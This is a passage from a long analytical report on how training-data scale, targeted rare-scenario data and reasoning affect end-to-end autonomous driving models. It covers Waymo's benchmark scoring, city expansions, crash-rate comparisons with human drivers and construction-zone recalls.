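To examine what the models had learned about surrounding traffic, Jeon and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from a model's internal activity where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later. If the probe does better with this activity than with the model's raw input, the model has probably computed something useful about that vehicle's movement. For the imitation model, this advantage grew until about 10,000 scenes and then levelled off. It was largest for vehicles driving straight and much smaller for those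 turning or reversing. With more data, the models attended less to distant vehicles, but among nearby ones they still didn't clearly single out those getting closer.

Information about the area where the other vehicle would be became prominent only in the last second before a collision. That is usually too late, because a car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs almost two seconds of hard braking to stop. However, the analysis covers only collisions, so it leaves out any cases where the model recognized a dangerous vehicle early and avoided the crash. A comparison with near misses would show whether late recognition is typical or specific to collisions.

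Late or wrong predictions seem to affect the driving. When Jeon and colleagues altered the imitation model's internal prediction for another vehicle, the model's own planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases. Correcting a mistaken prediction often moved the plan back towards a safer path. However, the researchers read these plans from the model's internal activity and didn't run them in the simulator.

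The models had also learned to depend on other traffic. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, which should make driving easier, the models left the road more often, probably because almost all of their training scenes contained several vehicles. The effect became smaller with more data but didn't disappear.

### Which hours to add

All of these curves treat one hour of data as equivalent to any other, but what an extra hour contributes depends on its contents. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, fitted a separate curve for each of nuPlan's four cities:

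improvement = a·(1 − exp(−n/τ))

Here n is the number of clips added from a city, a is the most that the city's data could add to the planner's score, and τ determines how soon the benefit runs out. The method always takes the next clip from the city whose curve is currently steepest, and within each city it takes the clips it ranks as most useful first. A planner trained this way matched the score from the full training set with 42% fewer clips.

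The score rises at different rates as data from different cities is added, and each city's data affects different parts of the score. A driving system learns different skills from Pittsburgh's winding suburban roads than from the dense traffic of Las Vegas, for instance. A company that added data at random would therefore gain less from each hour of data than one that chose the best data available. However, the test used the same four cities as the training data, so the method found the best mixture for those cities, and a new city might need a different one.

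Skills also improve at different points as a dataset grows. With fewer than 4,000 training scenes, the planner by Holtz and colleagues succeeded less than half the time at each of five skills, including merging, overtaking and giving way. After they added 8,000 scenes, its overall success rate rose from 55% to 73%. It also learned to move out of the way of an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which it hadn't done with less data. Its success rate at giving way rose from 47% to 77%, although the published scores suggest this part of the test has only about ten routes.

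A fairly unusual skill appeared as the data grew, but this is less encouraging for the long tail than it looks. Holtz and colleagues generated the 8,000 extra scenes in the simulator and spread them evenly across the different kinds of scenario, so emergency vehicles appeared far more often than they would on a real road.

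## Collecting rare situations on purpose

Companies can collect extra recordings of rare situations, much as Holtz and colleagues generated extra emergency-vehicle scenes in a simulator. Such targeted data adds training examples of one kind of situation that was chosen because the model handles it badly. Comparing targeted data with general growth in the dataset tests the fourth premise, that error falls in rare situations as it does in common ones.

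### Two weak spots in two million examples

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They worked at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and at CASIA, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They sorted 4 million examples of human driving, about 30,000 hours, into 23 scenario types.

They first measured the effect of general dataset growth by training the same planner on 10,000 to 4 million examples. Its displacement error fell in proportion to X^(−0.188), where X is the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes about 40 times as much data (2^(1/0.188)). The fitted curve has no error floor, so the actual amount needed may be higher.

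In a closed-loop test on 100 reconstructed drives, progress and route-following kept improving with more data, but gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Too little training can't easily explain the slowdown, because Zheng and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, whereas Naumann and colleagues had cut training short on their largest datasets. Zheng and colleagues suspect that small improvements in the planned path no longer affect safety in most scenes, and that further gains therefore depend on the mix of data.

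To test this, they kept the total at 2 million examples but included more of two types that the planner handled badly. Judging by their labels, one is changing lanes to turn off onto a side road, and the other is joining a main road from a side road.

| Scenario type | Original data | First increase | Second increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving for a side road | 4,972 examples, error 0.788 | 7,218 examples, error 0.711 | 21,836 examples, error 0.529 |
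| Joining a main road | 643 examples, error 0.786 | 1,485 examples, error 0.653 | 2,569 examples, error 0.593 |

Zheng and colleagues report that doubling the examples cut error by 9.7% to 16.9%, and that quadrupling them cut it by 22.8% to 32.9%. The "doubling" was an increase of 45% for one type and 131% for the other. The 22.8% also looks like a mistake, since the published errors work out to a 24.6% cut.

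These gains are about what we would expect from growing the whole dataset. Quadrupling the dataset without changing its mix would also quadruple the examples of joining a main road, and the general curve gives a 23% lower error. Quadrupling only those examples lowered the error by 25%, with about 1,900 extra examples instead of 6 million. So the fourth premise, that rare situations improve with general growth, is probably true, but growing the whole dataset is a very inefficient way to improve them.

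A company that still has to record the data may save much less. Joining a main road made up one example in 3,100, so a fleet driving at random would have to record about 6 million more examples to find another 1,900. Targeting takes little extra driving if the company has a store of unused recordings or knows where to look. A test driver can use the same slip road all day, but can't plan to encounter unpredictable events such as a loose horse.

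Both types are also ordinary manoeuvres. Zheng and colleagues published errors for only these two, so we can't tell whether errors rose for other types that lost examples to make room.

### Familiar parts in a new combination

Zheng and colleagues also tested how a planner handles types of situation that are missing from its training data. They removed two types, edging past an obstacle on a highway and queuing to turn, and trained on the other 21. With 50,000 training examples, error was higher on the missing types than on similar types the planner had trained on. With 2 million, the gap was much smaller, and error on the highway type was lower than on the similar types.

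The researchers think the planner learned high-speed driving from some scenes and passing obstacles slowly from others, then combined the two. If so, t, the share of unseen types that a model handles correctly, rose as the data grew. But the test covered two types, and neither contained anything as unfamiliar as floodwater. The test was also open-loop, and a planner can stay close to a recorded path around an obstacle and still clip the obstacle.

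### From cars to trucks

A later experiment with trucks also favours targeted data. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks*, Das, Buxbaum and colleagues (2026) started with Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that NVIDIA developed for cars. A VLA adds a part that plans a path to a network pretrained on images and text. The team trained one version on 229 truck scenes involving construction zones or accidents, and another on 14,891 general truck scenes, about 65 times as many.

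On 26 new construction and accident scenes, the targeted version had a displacement error of 1.17 m and the general version 1.29 m, compared with 2.64 m for the original model. With the same number of training scenes, targeted data gave errors 19–26% lower than general data.

Most of the improvement probably came from learning to drive a truck at all, since the general scenes produced 92% of the reduction that the targeted ones did. The result also depends on the measure, as the general version was slightly ahead when each model proposed 16 paths and only the best one counted. Like the Li Auto experiment, this was an open-loop test.

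### Searching a fleet's recordings

A large fleet has probably recorded many rare scenes that nobody has looked at. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searches for them. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of recordings, software applied rules such as "an oncoming vehicle cuts across the car's path" to automatic labels, with help from Google's Gemini model. The software selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers rejected about 70% of those. The remaining miles were 0.03% of the driving, or about one mile in 3,100. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* gives 0.003%, which doesn't match these numbers.

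Waymo used this method to build a public dataset of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long. The clips fall into eleven groups, including construction, cyclists, vehicles that cut in, and debris, a group that also includes animals and flooded roads. Another group, Spotlight, contains hand-picked difficult scenes, some of them found by using Gemini to search for particular unusual objects.

Training on the mined scenes raised a baseline model's score only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22 on Waymo's ten-point scale. Giving the model more cameras then added another 0.08.

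Other search methods depend less on fixed rules. *nuReasoning* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate how unusual 30-second clips were, but a clip qualified only if the unusual element made the car brake, swerve, wait or otherwise change its behaviour. A clip of a car driving into a flood without slowing might therefore not qualify. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) instead adds up the rarity of the individual things in an image. This method would probably miss Koopman's construction worker holding a stop sign, because people, poles and signs are all common.

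### What Waymo's score measures

For each test clip, human raters score three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. At least one of the three must score at least 6.

A model's plan receives the rating of a path that it follows closely enough. At normal speeds, this means staying within 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 m and 7.2 m after five. For a plan outside those limits, the score is

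score = s × 0.1^(r − 1)

where s is the path's rating and r is the plan's distance from it, divided by the distance allowed. The score can't fall below 4. A plan at 1.4 times the allowed distance from a path rated 10 has already dropped to that minimum. The final result is the average over the eleven groups.

The minimum score of 4 makes the average hard to interpret. A plan to drive into a crowd gets a 4, and so does a safe plan that no rater considered. An average of 8.13 could mean that every plan was fairly good, or that 5% of plans scored 4 and the rest averaged 8.35.

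Scores have risen slowly since the dataset came out. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) had the highest score in Waymo's 2025 competition, 7.99. *DriveMA* (2026) raised the record to 8.079. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, October 2026) reached 8.135, the best published result. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

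The path actually driven in Waymo's validation clips scores 8.13, according to Rowe and colleagues. The best model now scores about the same, although on different clips. The test is open-loop and covers only five seconds of driving, so it can't show whether a car would get through a whole construction zone.

Models still score lower on the hardest scenes. Swin-Trajectory, a simpler model from 2025, scores 7.54 overall and 6.67 on Spotlight. A smaller version of DriveMA scores 8.06 and 7.25. Both scores rose by between 0.5 and 0.6, so the gap between overall and Spotlight scores hardly changed. Some of that gap may exist because few paths through a Spotlight scene deserve a high rating.

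The dataset also mixes rare situations with new places. Most clips come from three cities, and several other cities appear only in the test set. Separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar cities would show how much of the difficulty comes from rare situations and how much from new places, but Waymo ranks models by their average score across the scenario groups.

### Making scenes that are too rare to find

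Some situations are so rare that even a huge archive contains only a few examples. *M4World* (2026) reports fewer than five clips of a truck carrying trees in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. It adapted a video generator to those clips and used it to produce more. A detector trained on the generated clips found substantially more of these trucks and did about as well as before on ordinary scenes.

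A car that detects a truck must still drive safely around it. *OpenLongTail* (2026) tests planners in a closed-loop simulator after extra training on recorded and generated rare scenes. Two versions trained on different mixtures scored 0.736 and 0.748 overall. The higher-scoring version did better around unusual vehicles but slightly worse around cyclists and in work zones, and both had a collision rate of 5.6%. One collision in 18 scenes would give that rate, so the test may have been very small.

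*RoboTron-Sim* (2025) creates simulated training scenes of both long-tail situations and common ones that are hard to drive in. Engineers can check the simulated common situations against plenty of real recordings, but they may have almost none for the long-tail situations.

### Models that explain their plans

A third approach is to improve how a model handles unfamiliar scenes instead of finding or making more of them. Before planning a path, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an NVIDIA model, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. In a construction area, for example, it might write that the car is moving right to avoid the barriers. NVIDIA trained and tested it on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, keeping the test areas separate from the training areas.

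Increasing the driving data from 500,000 to 2 million video clips reduced the error of a small version of the model only from 0.880 to 0.874 m, although the amount of training stayed fixed. Adding explanations helped more. Compared with training the same model only on paths, it reduced error by 5% on ordinary scenes (from 0.834 to 0.794 m) and by 13% on difficult ones (from 0.994 to 0.868 m). In a closed-loop test of 75 difficult scenes, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% (±3 points) to 11% (±2 points), but the rate of close encounters barely changed.

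Explanations might improve driving by helping a model work out the right action as it writes, or by teaching it more when its training data includes reasons. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested the first possibility in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. Their dataset has 1,000 uncommon scenarios, including road closures, accidents and bad weather. A plan like an expert's scores 10, a safe plan that ignores the driving instruction scores 4, and a crash scores 0.

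NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 did best, with 5.06, while two conventional planners scored 3.29 and 3.52. But Alpamayo 2 scored slightly higher, 5.10, without its written reasoning. Of the other three reasoning models tested this way, two improved slightly and one got slightly worse. Even when Wagner and colleagues turned the Alpamayo models' reasoning into nonsense, the plans got only moderately worse. So these models' advantage in unusual scenes probably comes mostly from their training.

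Seo and Joa found that the reasoning had somewhat more influence. In a closed-loop simulator, removing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning reduced the number of scenes it passed from 252 to 243 out of 300 and raised at-fault collisions from 13 to 21. These scenes were not specifically rare. On Waymo's rare scenes, reducing the reasoning's influence to a quarter lowered the score from 8.24 to 8.14, but doubling its influence lowered it more, to 7.97. Seo and Joa's best system adjusts this influence as it plans, because reasoning that misreads a scene can make a plan worse.

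*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found no clear benefit from written reasoning on nuPlan, which contains mostly ordinary driving. A model given no images planned about as well as one that used both images and reasoning. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) objects that this work compared differently trained models and never changed the meaning of a single model's reasoning. The test by Wagner and colleagues, which used corrupted reasoning, comes closer to doing that.

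Some models may also understand unusual scenes better than they drive in them. Wagner and colleagues had a simple program carry out the actions that each model described, such as slowing down and steering left. This improved the scores of eight of the ten models. It didn't help the two Alpamayo models, because their own plans were better than the actions they described.

### Situations nobody has listed

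The main objection to targeted data is that it works only for situations someone has thought of. Waymo's rules specify the events to look for, and someone has to tell a video generator what to show. *M4World* says that engineers usually define long-tail cases "case by case". If the tail is as heavy as Koopman fears, no list of such cases will be complete.

Open-ended searches weaken the objection a little. A model that looks for anything unusual can find events no engineer listed, but only if the fleet has already recorded them.

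A stronger reply from supporters of broad pretraining is that a network trained on a wide range of images and text may recognize a flood or a loose horse the first time it sees one on the road. The experiments by Rowe and colleagues are a useful test of this because they trained versions of the same model with and without rare scenes. All the scores below are for Waymo's validation clips.

| Training | Score |
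|---|---|
| Images and text only, no driving | 5.59 |
| Plus 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan | 7.74 |
| Plus 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes | 7.95 |
| Plus both | 8.12 |
| Plus both, without written explanations | 7.94 |
| Plus both, and writing out its reasoning during the test | 8.08 |
| The path actually driven | 8.13 |

Broad pretraining alone was not enough, and a larger model with no driving data did slightly worse, at 5.40. But adding ordinary driving data from Japan, where traffic keeps left, closed 85% of the gap to the path actually driven. The test used American scenes chosen for their rarity, and the model had not trained on any of Waymo's data. This is good evidence that developers don't need to collect every rare situation separately.

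The improvement doesn't show that the model understood what was unusual about each scene. The model had no practice at planning a path before it trained on the driving data, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to keep its lane and choose a sensible speed. Training on 11 hours of rare scenes also worked better than training on 83 hours of ordinary driving, though some of that advantage may have come from the rare scenes' cameras and streets, which were more like those in the test.

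Training the model on written explanations raised its score from 7.94 to 8.12, but having it write explanations during the test brought no further gain. This fits the results of Wagner and colleagues and suggests that explanations are useful mainly as training material.

General-purpose models are a more direct test of broad knowledge because they have no special training in driving. On the scenarios that Wagner and colleagues collected, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.05, both higher than the two conventional planners. But a model that always stayed safe and ignored its instructions would also score about 4, and an average of 4 could include crashes. Newer general models are stronger and may do better.

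None of these experiments fully tests a model in an unforeseen situation. Waymo used the same search rules to select its training and test scenes, so a model trained on the rare scenes had already seen the kinds of event in the test. Researchers could remove every debris scene from the driving data, train on the other groups, and measure how much worse the model does on debris. Zheng and colleagues did this with their two missing types, but both were made up of familiar parts, and a fair test of the reply would need events with unfamiliar ones.

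## How companies enter new cities, and their crash rates there

By the time the public can ride in a robotaxi in a new city, the company has usually recorded local driving, adjusted its software, chosen which roads to use and arranged for people to help the cars remotely. Any of these could explain why the service goes well, so a launch isn't a true zero-shot test of driving in a new city. Launches are still worth studying because they provide hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, which the experiments lack.

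Waymo had 13 operating areas in the United States in mid-November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). In July, Quartz (2026) listed 11 existing areas and four cities that were about to start, which would make 15. The 13 are probably those 11 plus San Diego and Tampa, which Waymo opened to everyone in October (Waymo, 2026). Of the other two cities, Las Vegas was still admitting riders gradually that month, and Denver had been due to start with employees only.

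### From the first drive to the first passenger

Waymo starts in a new city with people driving its cars. In February 2026 it began manual driving in Sacramento so that its system could learn what the company called the city's "unique dynamics". Its work in Tokyo also began with human drivers collecting data, according to a Reuters report that *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* cites. These drives presumably also help with mapping, since Waymo's cars use only roads the company has already mapped, according to analysts quoted by Quartz.

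The software then drives with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo says in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that it compares the system's performance in the new city with "a proven baseline" and refines the AI where local conditions cause trouble. The first comparison comes close to measuring the cross-city gap and would be very useful evidence, but Waymo gives no figures from it and says only that local differences are "becoming fewer with every city".

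Companies next offer driverless trips to employees, then to invited riders and finally to everyone. In November 2025 Waymo planned to start driverless trips in Dallas within weeks. Waymo says it admitted its first public riders there in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August. It planned to start driverless testing on Dallas freeways after that.

Waymo also limits where its cars can go. Its Las Vegas service covered 24 square miles in October 2026. Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 service areas, and it paused freeway driving everywhere in November after California banned it.

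The streets also tend to be slow. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute, covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. Of Waymo's driverless crashes that were serious enough to report to the police, 48% happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human figure is somewhat too low, because the speed limit is missing for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. None of the cities in Waymo's crash statistics gets much snow. Denver, which is not among them, does, and Waymo designed the system in its Ojai vehicle partly for snowier roads.

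In California, two regulators have to approve each expansion of the operating domain. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars can drive safely in the new area, and the Public Utilities Commission reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers. The dates below come from the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Area | DMV approval | Commission approval |
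|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | November 2025 | August 2026 |

Waymo took almost four years to go from San Francisco to statewide expansion, with new data and new software at each step. So this history doesn't show how a model trained only in San Francisco would have driven in San Diego.

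After the service opens, the cars can still request remote help from human agents, which Waymo credits with helping it expand safely. Waymo's crash rate therefore measures the cars and the agents together. If the software had more trouble in a new city, requests for help might rise without any increase in crashes. Requests per mile in each city would be a more sensitive measure of the performance gap between cities than crashes are, but Waymo's crash statistics don't include them.

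### What the companies say about new places

Waymo (2025) makes the general claim that driving in five or more large cities and testing elsewhere, including Tokyo, has made its system "robust and adaptable". The pace of its expansion gives this some support. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and then added ten more areas by November 2026. It couldn't have expanded this quickly if its system needed years of work in each city. But money, staff and experience with regulators must have helped too, and new countries still take a long time. Waymo doesn't expect its first riders in Toronto until 2028.

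Wayve, whose software drives under human supervision, has published more about local data, though all the figures are its own. Its British-trained model's performance lagged when the company first tested it in the United States with no American data, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. Performance improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving, and 40-fold after another 400 hours. Wayve collected the 500 hours in eight weeks and described the result as approaching its British performance.

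Multiples like these are hard to interpret without knowing the starting level. A fivefold improvement could mean that the supervising driver took over every five miles instead of every mile. But if the figures are roughly right, they are good evidence that a modest amount of local data closes most of the gap between countries, as RoCA's results suggested for Boston and Singapore.

The 500 hours of recordings are also a reason to think that the gap came from ordinary driving. At an average of 25 miles per hour, they cover 12,500 miles. If a situation comes up once every ten million miles, the chance of meeting it in that distance is about one in 800. The recordings can therefore have contained very few long-tail events of any particular kind, so Wayve's model must have improved by learning about turns on red lights, freeway merges and driving on the right.

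In Japan, Wayve's system drove on the first day, and a month of local data doubled its score on an internal measure, according to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025). EVMagz reports that after optimisation, Wayve's performance rose by as much as 150% in Britain, 190% in Germany, 210% in the United States and 275% in Japan. Britain is Wayve's home market, so if the four figures are comparable, much of the Japanese gain probably came from general improvement rather than from adapting to Japan.

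Wayve has also claimed that training on British, American and German data together worked better in every region than training on local data alone, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. As in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the combined data included some from the test location, so the result doesn't show how well a model performs in a country missing from its training data.

Wayve (2025) described a tour of 90 cities in 90 days that comes closer to that. The company had never tested its system in 62% of the cities, and it used one model in all of them without retraining. The tour included more than 10,000 hours of driving, half of them in dense urban areas. But a safety driver supervised throughout and could correct mistakes that a robotaxi would have to handle alone. Comparing how often drivers took over per mile in familiar and unfamiliar cities would make the tour a real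 test of transfer.

Tesla has less experience running robotaxis in different places. According to InsideEVs, its service had reached only Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area by late 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. Musk estimates that safe unsupervised driving needs about 10 billion miles of data in total, but his estimate doesn't specify how much must come from each city.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

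Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that its approach works. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, so both the human and Waymo rates exclude freeways. Because human crash rates are much higher in some districts than in others, it weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without this last adjustment, the reduction in injury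 crashes would still be about 74%.

The table lists the results by city, from the oldest market to the newest. Waymo's rates and mileages imply 183 injury crashes in all. The 95% intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on the implied counts, which assumes the human rate is known exactly.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
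| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | 71% (62–78%) |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | 90% (87–93%) |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | 65% (55–74%) |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | 84% (71–92%) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | 87% (74–95%) |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

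Austin and Atlanta, the two newer markets, show larger crash reductions relative to human drivers than Phoenix and Los Angeles, mostly because people crash more on the streets Waymo uses there. Waymo's own crash rate is a better guide to whether its driving got worse in a new city, and it varies much less between cities than the human rate. Austin's rate is about the same as Phoenix's. Atlanta's is 44% higher, but it is based on seven crashes, so chance could easily account for the difference. There is therefore no sign of a large gap between cities in ordinary driving by the time a service is established, although Atlanta has too few crashes to rule out a moderate one there.

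Austin's rate has also fallen as Waymo has driven more there. It was 0.65 per million miles in Waymo's earlier figures, which run to December 2025, and 0.52 six months later. This is very weak evidence that the system improves with local experience, because there were only seven crashes in the first 10.7 million miles and four in the next 10.3 million.

The published rates imply three serious crashes across all five areas, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The newer markets have too few miles to show a reduction on their own. Atlanta had no serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. Its 95% interval runs from zero to 0.43 serious crashes per million miles, almost twice the human rate of 0.22. Austin's interval reaches 0.18, just above the human rate of 0.17. The "100%" reductions that Waymo reports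 for these two cities are therefore compatible with no reduction. A city with a human rate of 0.2 would need about 18 million miles without a serious crash before the top of its interval fell below that rate.

Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare them separately.

The comparison omits eight of the 13 operating areas, including San Antonio, where floodwater carried away one of Waymo's cars. Injury crashes are common enough that about three million miles of driving in a city would probably reveal a reduction as large as the average one. If Waymo published figures for each new city when it reached that distance, outsiders could check whether newer launches are safer from the start.

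### How far to trust the comparison

Teoh and colleagues assessed Waymo's safety independently, though they had to rely on its mileage figures. They read the crash descriptions that companies file with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

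Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate, so it isn't evidence that the system failed to transfer.

San Francisco is more puzzling, since Waymo reports its second-highest mileage there and a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two analyses differ mainly in their crash rates for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco region, or 1.87 after Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, while Waymo's rate is 6.71. For Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same correction brings the two analyses' human rates to within about 2% of each other.

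The likely explanation is that the IIHS region includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weights its human rate towards the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving. Waymo's choice is probably fairer, but the 90% figure depends heavily on it. Against the corrected IIHS rate, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would still be much lower, by about 64%.

Peer-reviewed work by Kusano and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million driverless miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). They later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone reported a crash to the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer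 bodily injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Injuries fell partly because robotaxis often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. This can't explain most of the fall, because crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened also fell by 82%, and airbags open in empty cars too. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's cars may be much safer than the average driver but less clearly safer than a careful one.

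### What crash reports reveal about other companies

NHTSA requires every company with automated cars on US roads to report crashes, but not the miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues calculated a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company had published enough mileage. After removing duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation on, they had 736 reports from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. Waymo filed 488, General Motors' former subsidiary Cruise 141, Amazon's Zoox 53 and all other companies 54. Waymo may have filed the most because it drove the most, so these counts don't show which company's cars are the most dangerous.

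Researchers can still compare the kinds of crash each company has without knowing its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that files reports. Its method can show whether crashes at junctions make up a larger share for one company than for human drivers, but that share can also rise because other kinds of crash became rarer. In the IIHS figures for driverless crashes worth reporting to the police, Cruise's car was at least possibly the main cause in 9 of 41 (22%) and Waymo's in 10 of 64 (16%). With so few crashes, this difference is too small to show that the companies differ.

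The IIHS sample ends before Tesla's robotaxi service began in 2025, so it can't be used to judge Tesla's robotaxis. Later reports would give a crash count, but calculating a rate also requires the number of miles driven. While monitors sit in the cars, that rate would describe the software and the monitor together, as Wayve's results do. The US reports cover only American roads, so they are of almost no use for judging Chinese operators such as Baidu, whose Apollo Go robotaxis drive mostly in Chinese cities. Waymo's record therefore can't be used as evidence about a company with different sensors, maps and remote staff.

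### Safe on average, unsafe in one situation

A company can have a low crash rate even if its cars repeatedly fail in one particular way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Waymo's cars met a flooded road once every million miles, drove into the water a third of the time, and injured someone in a tenth of those cases. Over 271 million miles, the cars would have driven into floods about 90 times and caused about nine more injury crashes. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

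The average would not show that a car fails one time in three in floods, even though both figures would be accurate. Likewise, a string of alarming incidents doesn't show that the cars are more dangerous than people overall.

Even among common types of crash, the reduction compared with human drivers varies widely. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Most of these rear-end crashes are probably other drivers' mistakes, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

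Crash rates leave out failures that don't cause a collision, such as a robotaxi illegally passing a stopped school bus or blocking a street. When San Diego's public transport agency opposed Waymo's expansion there, it feared that stalled cars would block buses and trolley tracks, and pointed to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 as an example. The Commission's staff set the objection aside because road safety is the DMV's responsibility and their own review covered only the passenger safety plan.

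## Failures on the road: construction zones, floods and school buses

Most of Waymo's recalls since late 2025 have concerned mistakes that usually cause no collision, such as driving past a stopped school bus or into a closed freeway lane. Waymo's crash figures were very good throughout this period, so these recalls are a useful test of the fifth premise, that lower measured error means fewer failures on the road.

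Outsiders can't test the premise directly, since Waymo doesn't publish its models' error for each software release. The best substitute is the recall reports it must file with NHTSA. Waymo writes these accounts of its mistakes itself, and they contain dates, counts and remedies, and often enough detail to tell whether a car failed to detect something or detected it and did the wrong thing. Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, it carries out a recall by installing new software or changing where and when the cars may drive, without sending them back to a dealer.

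### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo launched its freeway rides in November 2025 (Parks, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). The failures that led to its first construction-zone recall began five months later. The table combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with the autumn figures in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

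| When in 2026 | Events | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19, Phoenix | 6 | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had better warning of closures |
| May 18, Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving, changed the software, resumed from June 25 |
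| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Entered closed lanes | Kept driving on freeways |
| November 9 | 3 | Entered closed lanes | Paused freeway rides in every market after California's order |

Waymo said that in the May events, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard. For example, a car might move away from a truck drifting towards it and end up among road workers. Waymo didn't specify which cause applied to which car.

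In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the signs that closed the ramps. But road authorities had planned those closures, so Waymo could also have kept its cars away without improving their vision. Its April fix partly took this approach. The fix may have worked in Phoenix, but it didn't prevent the May events, in which the cars encountered cones instead of ramp signs.

The June remedy, which covered 3,871 vehicles, went further. Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. It also expanded the help remote staff could give a car inside a zone. But slowing down depends on the software detecting a possible zone, and detection was one of the things that had failed.

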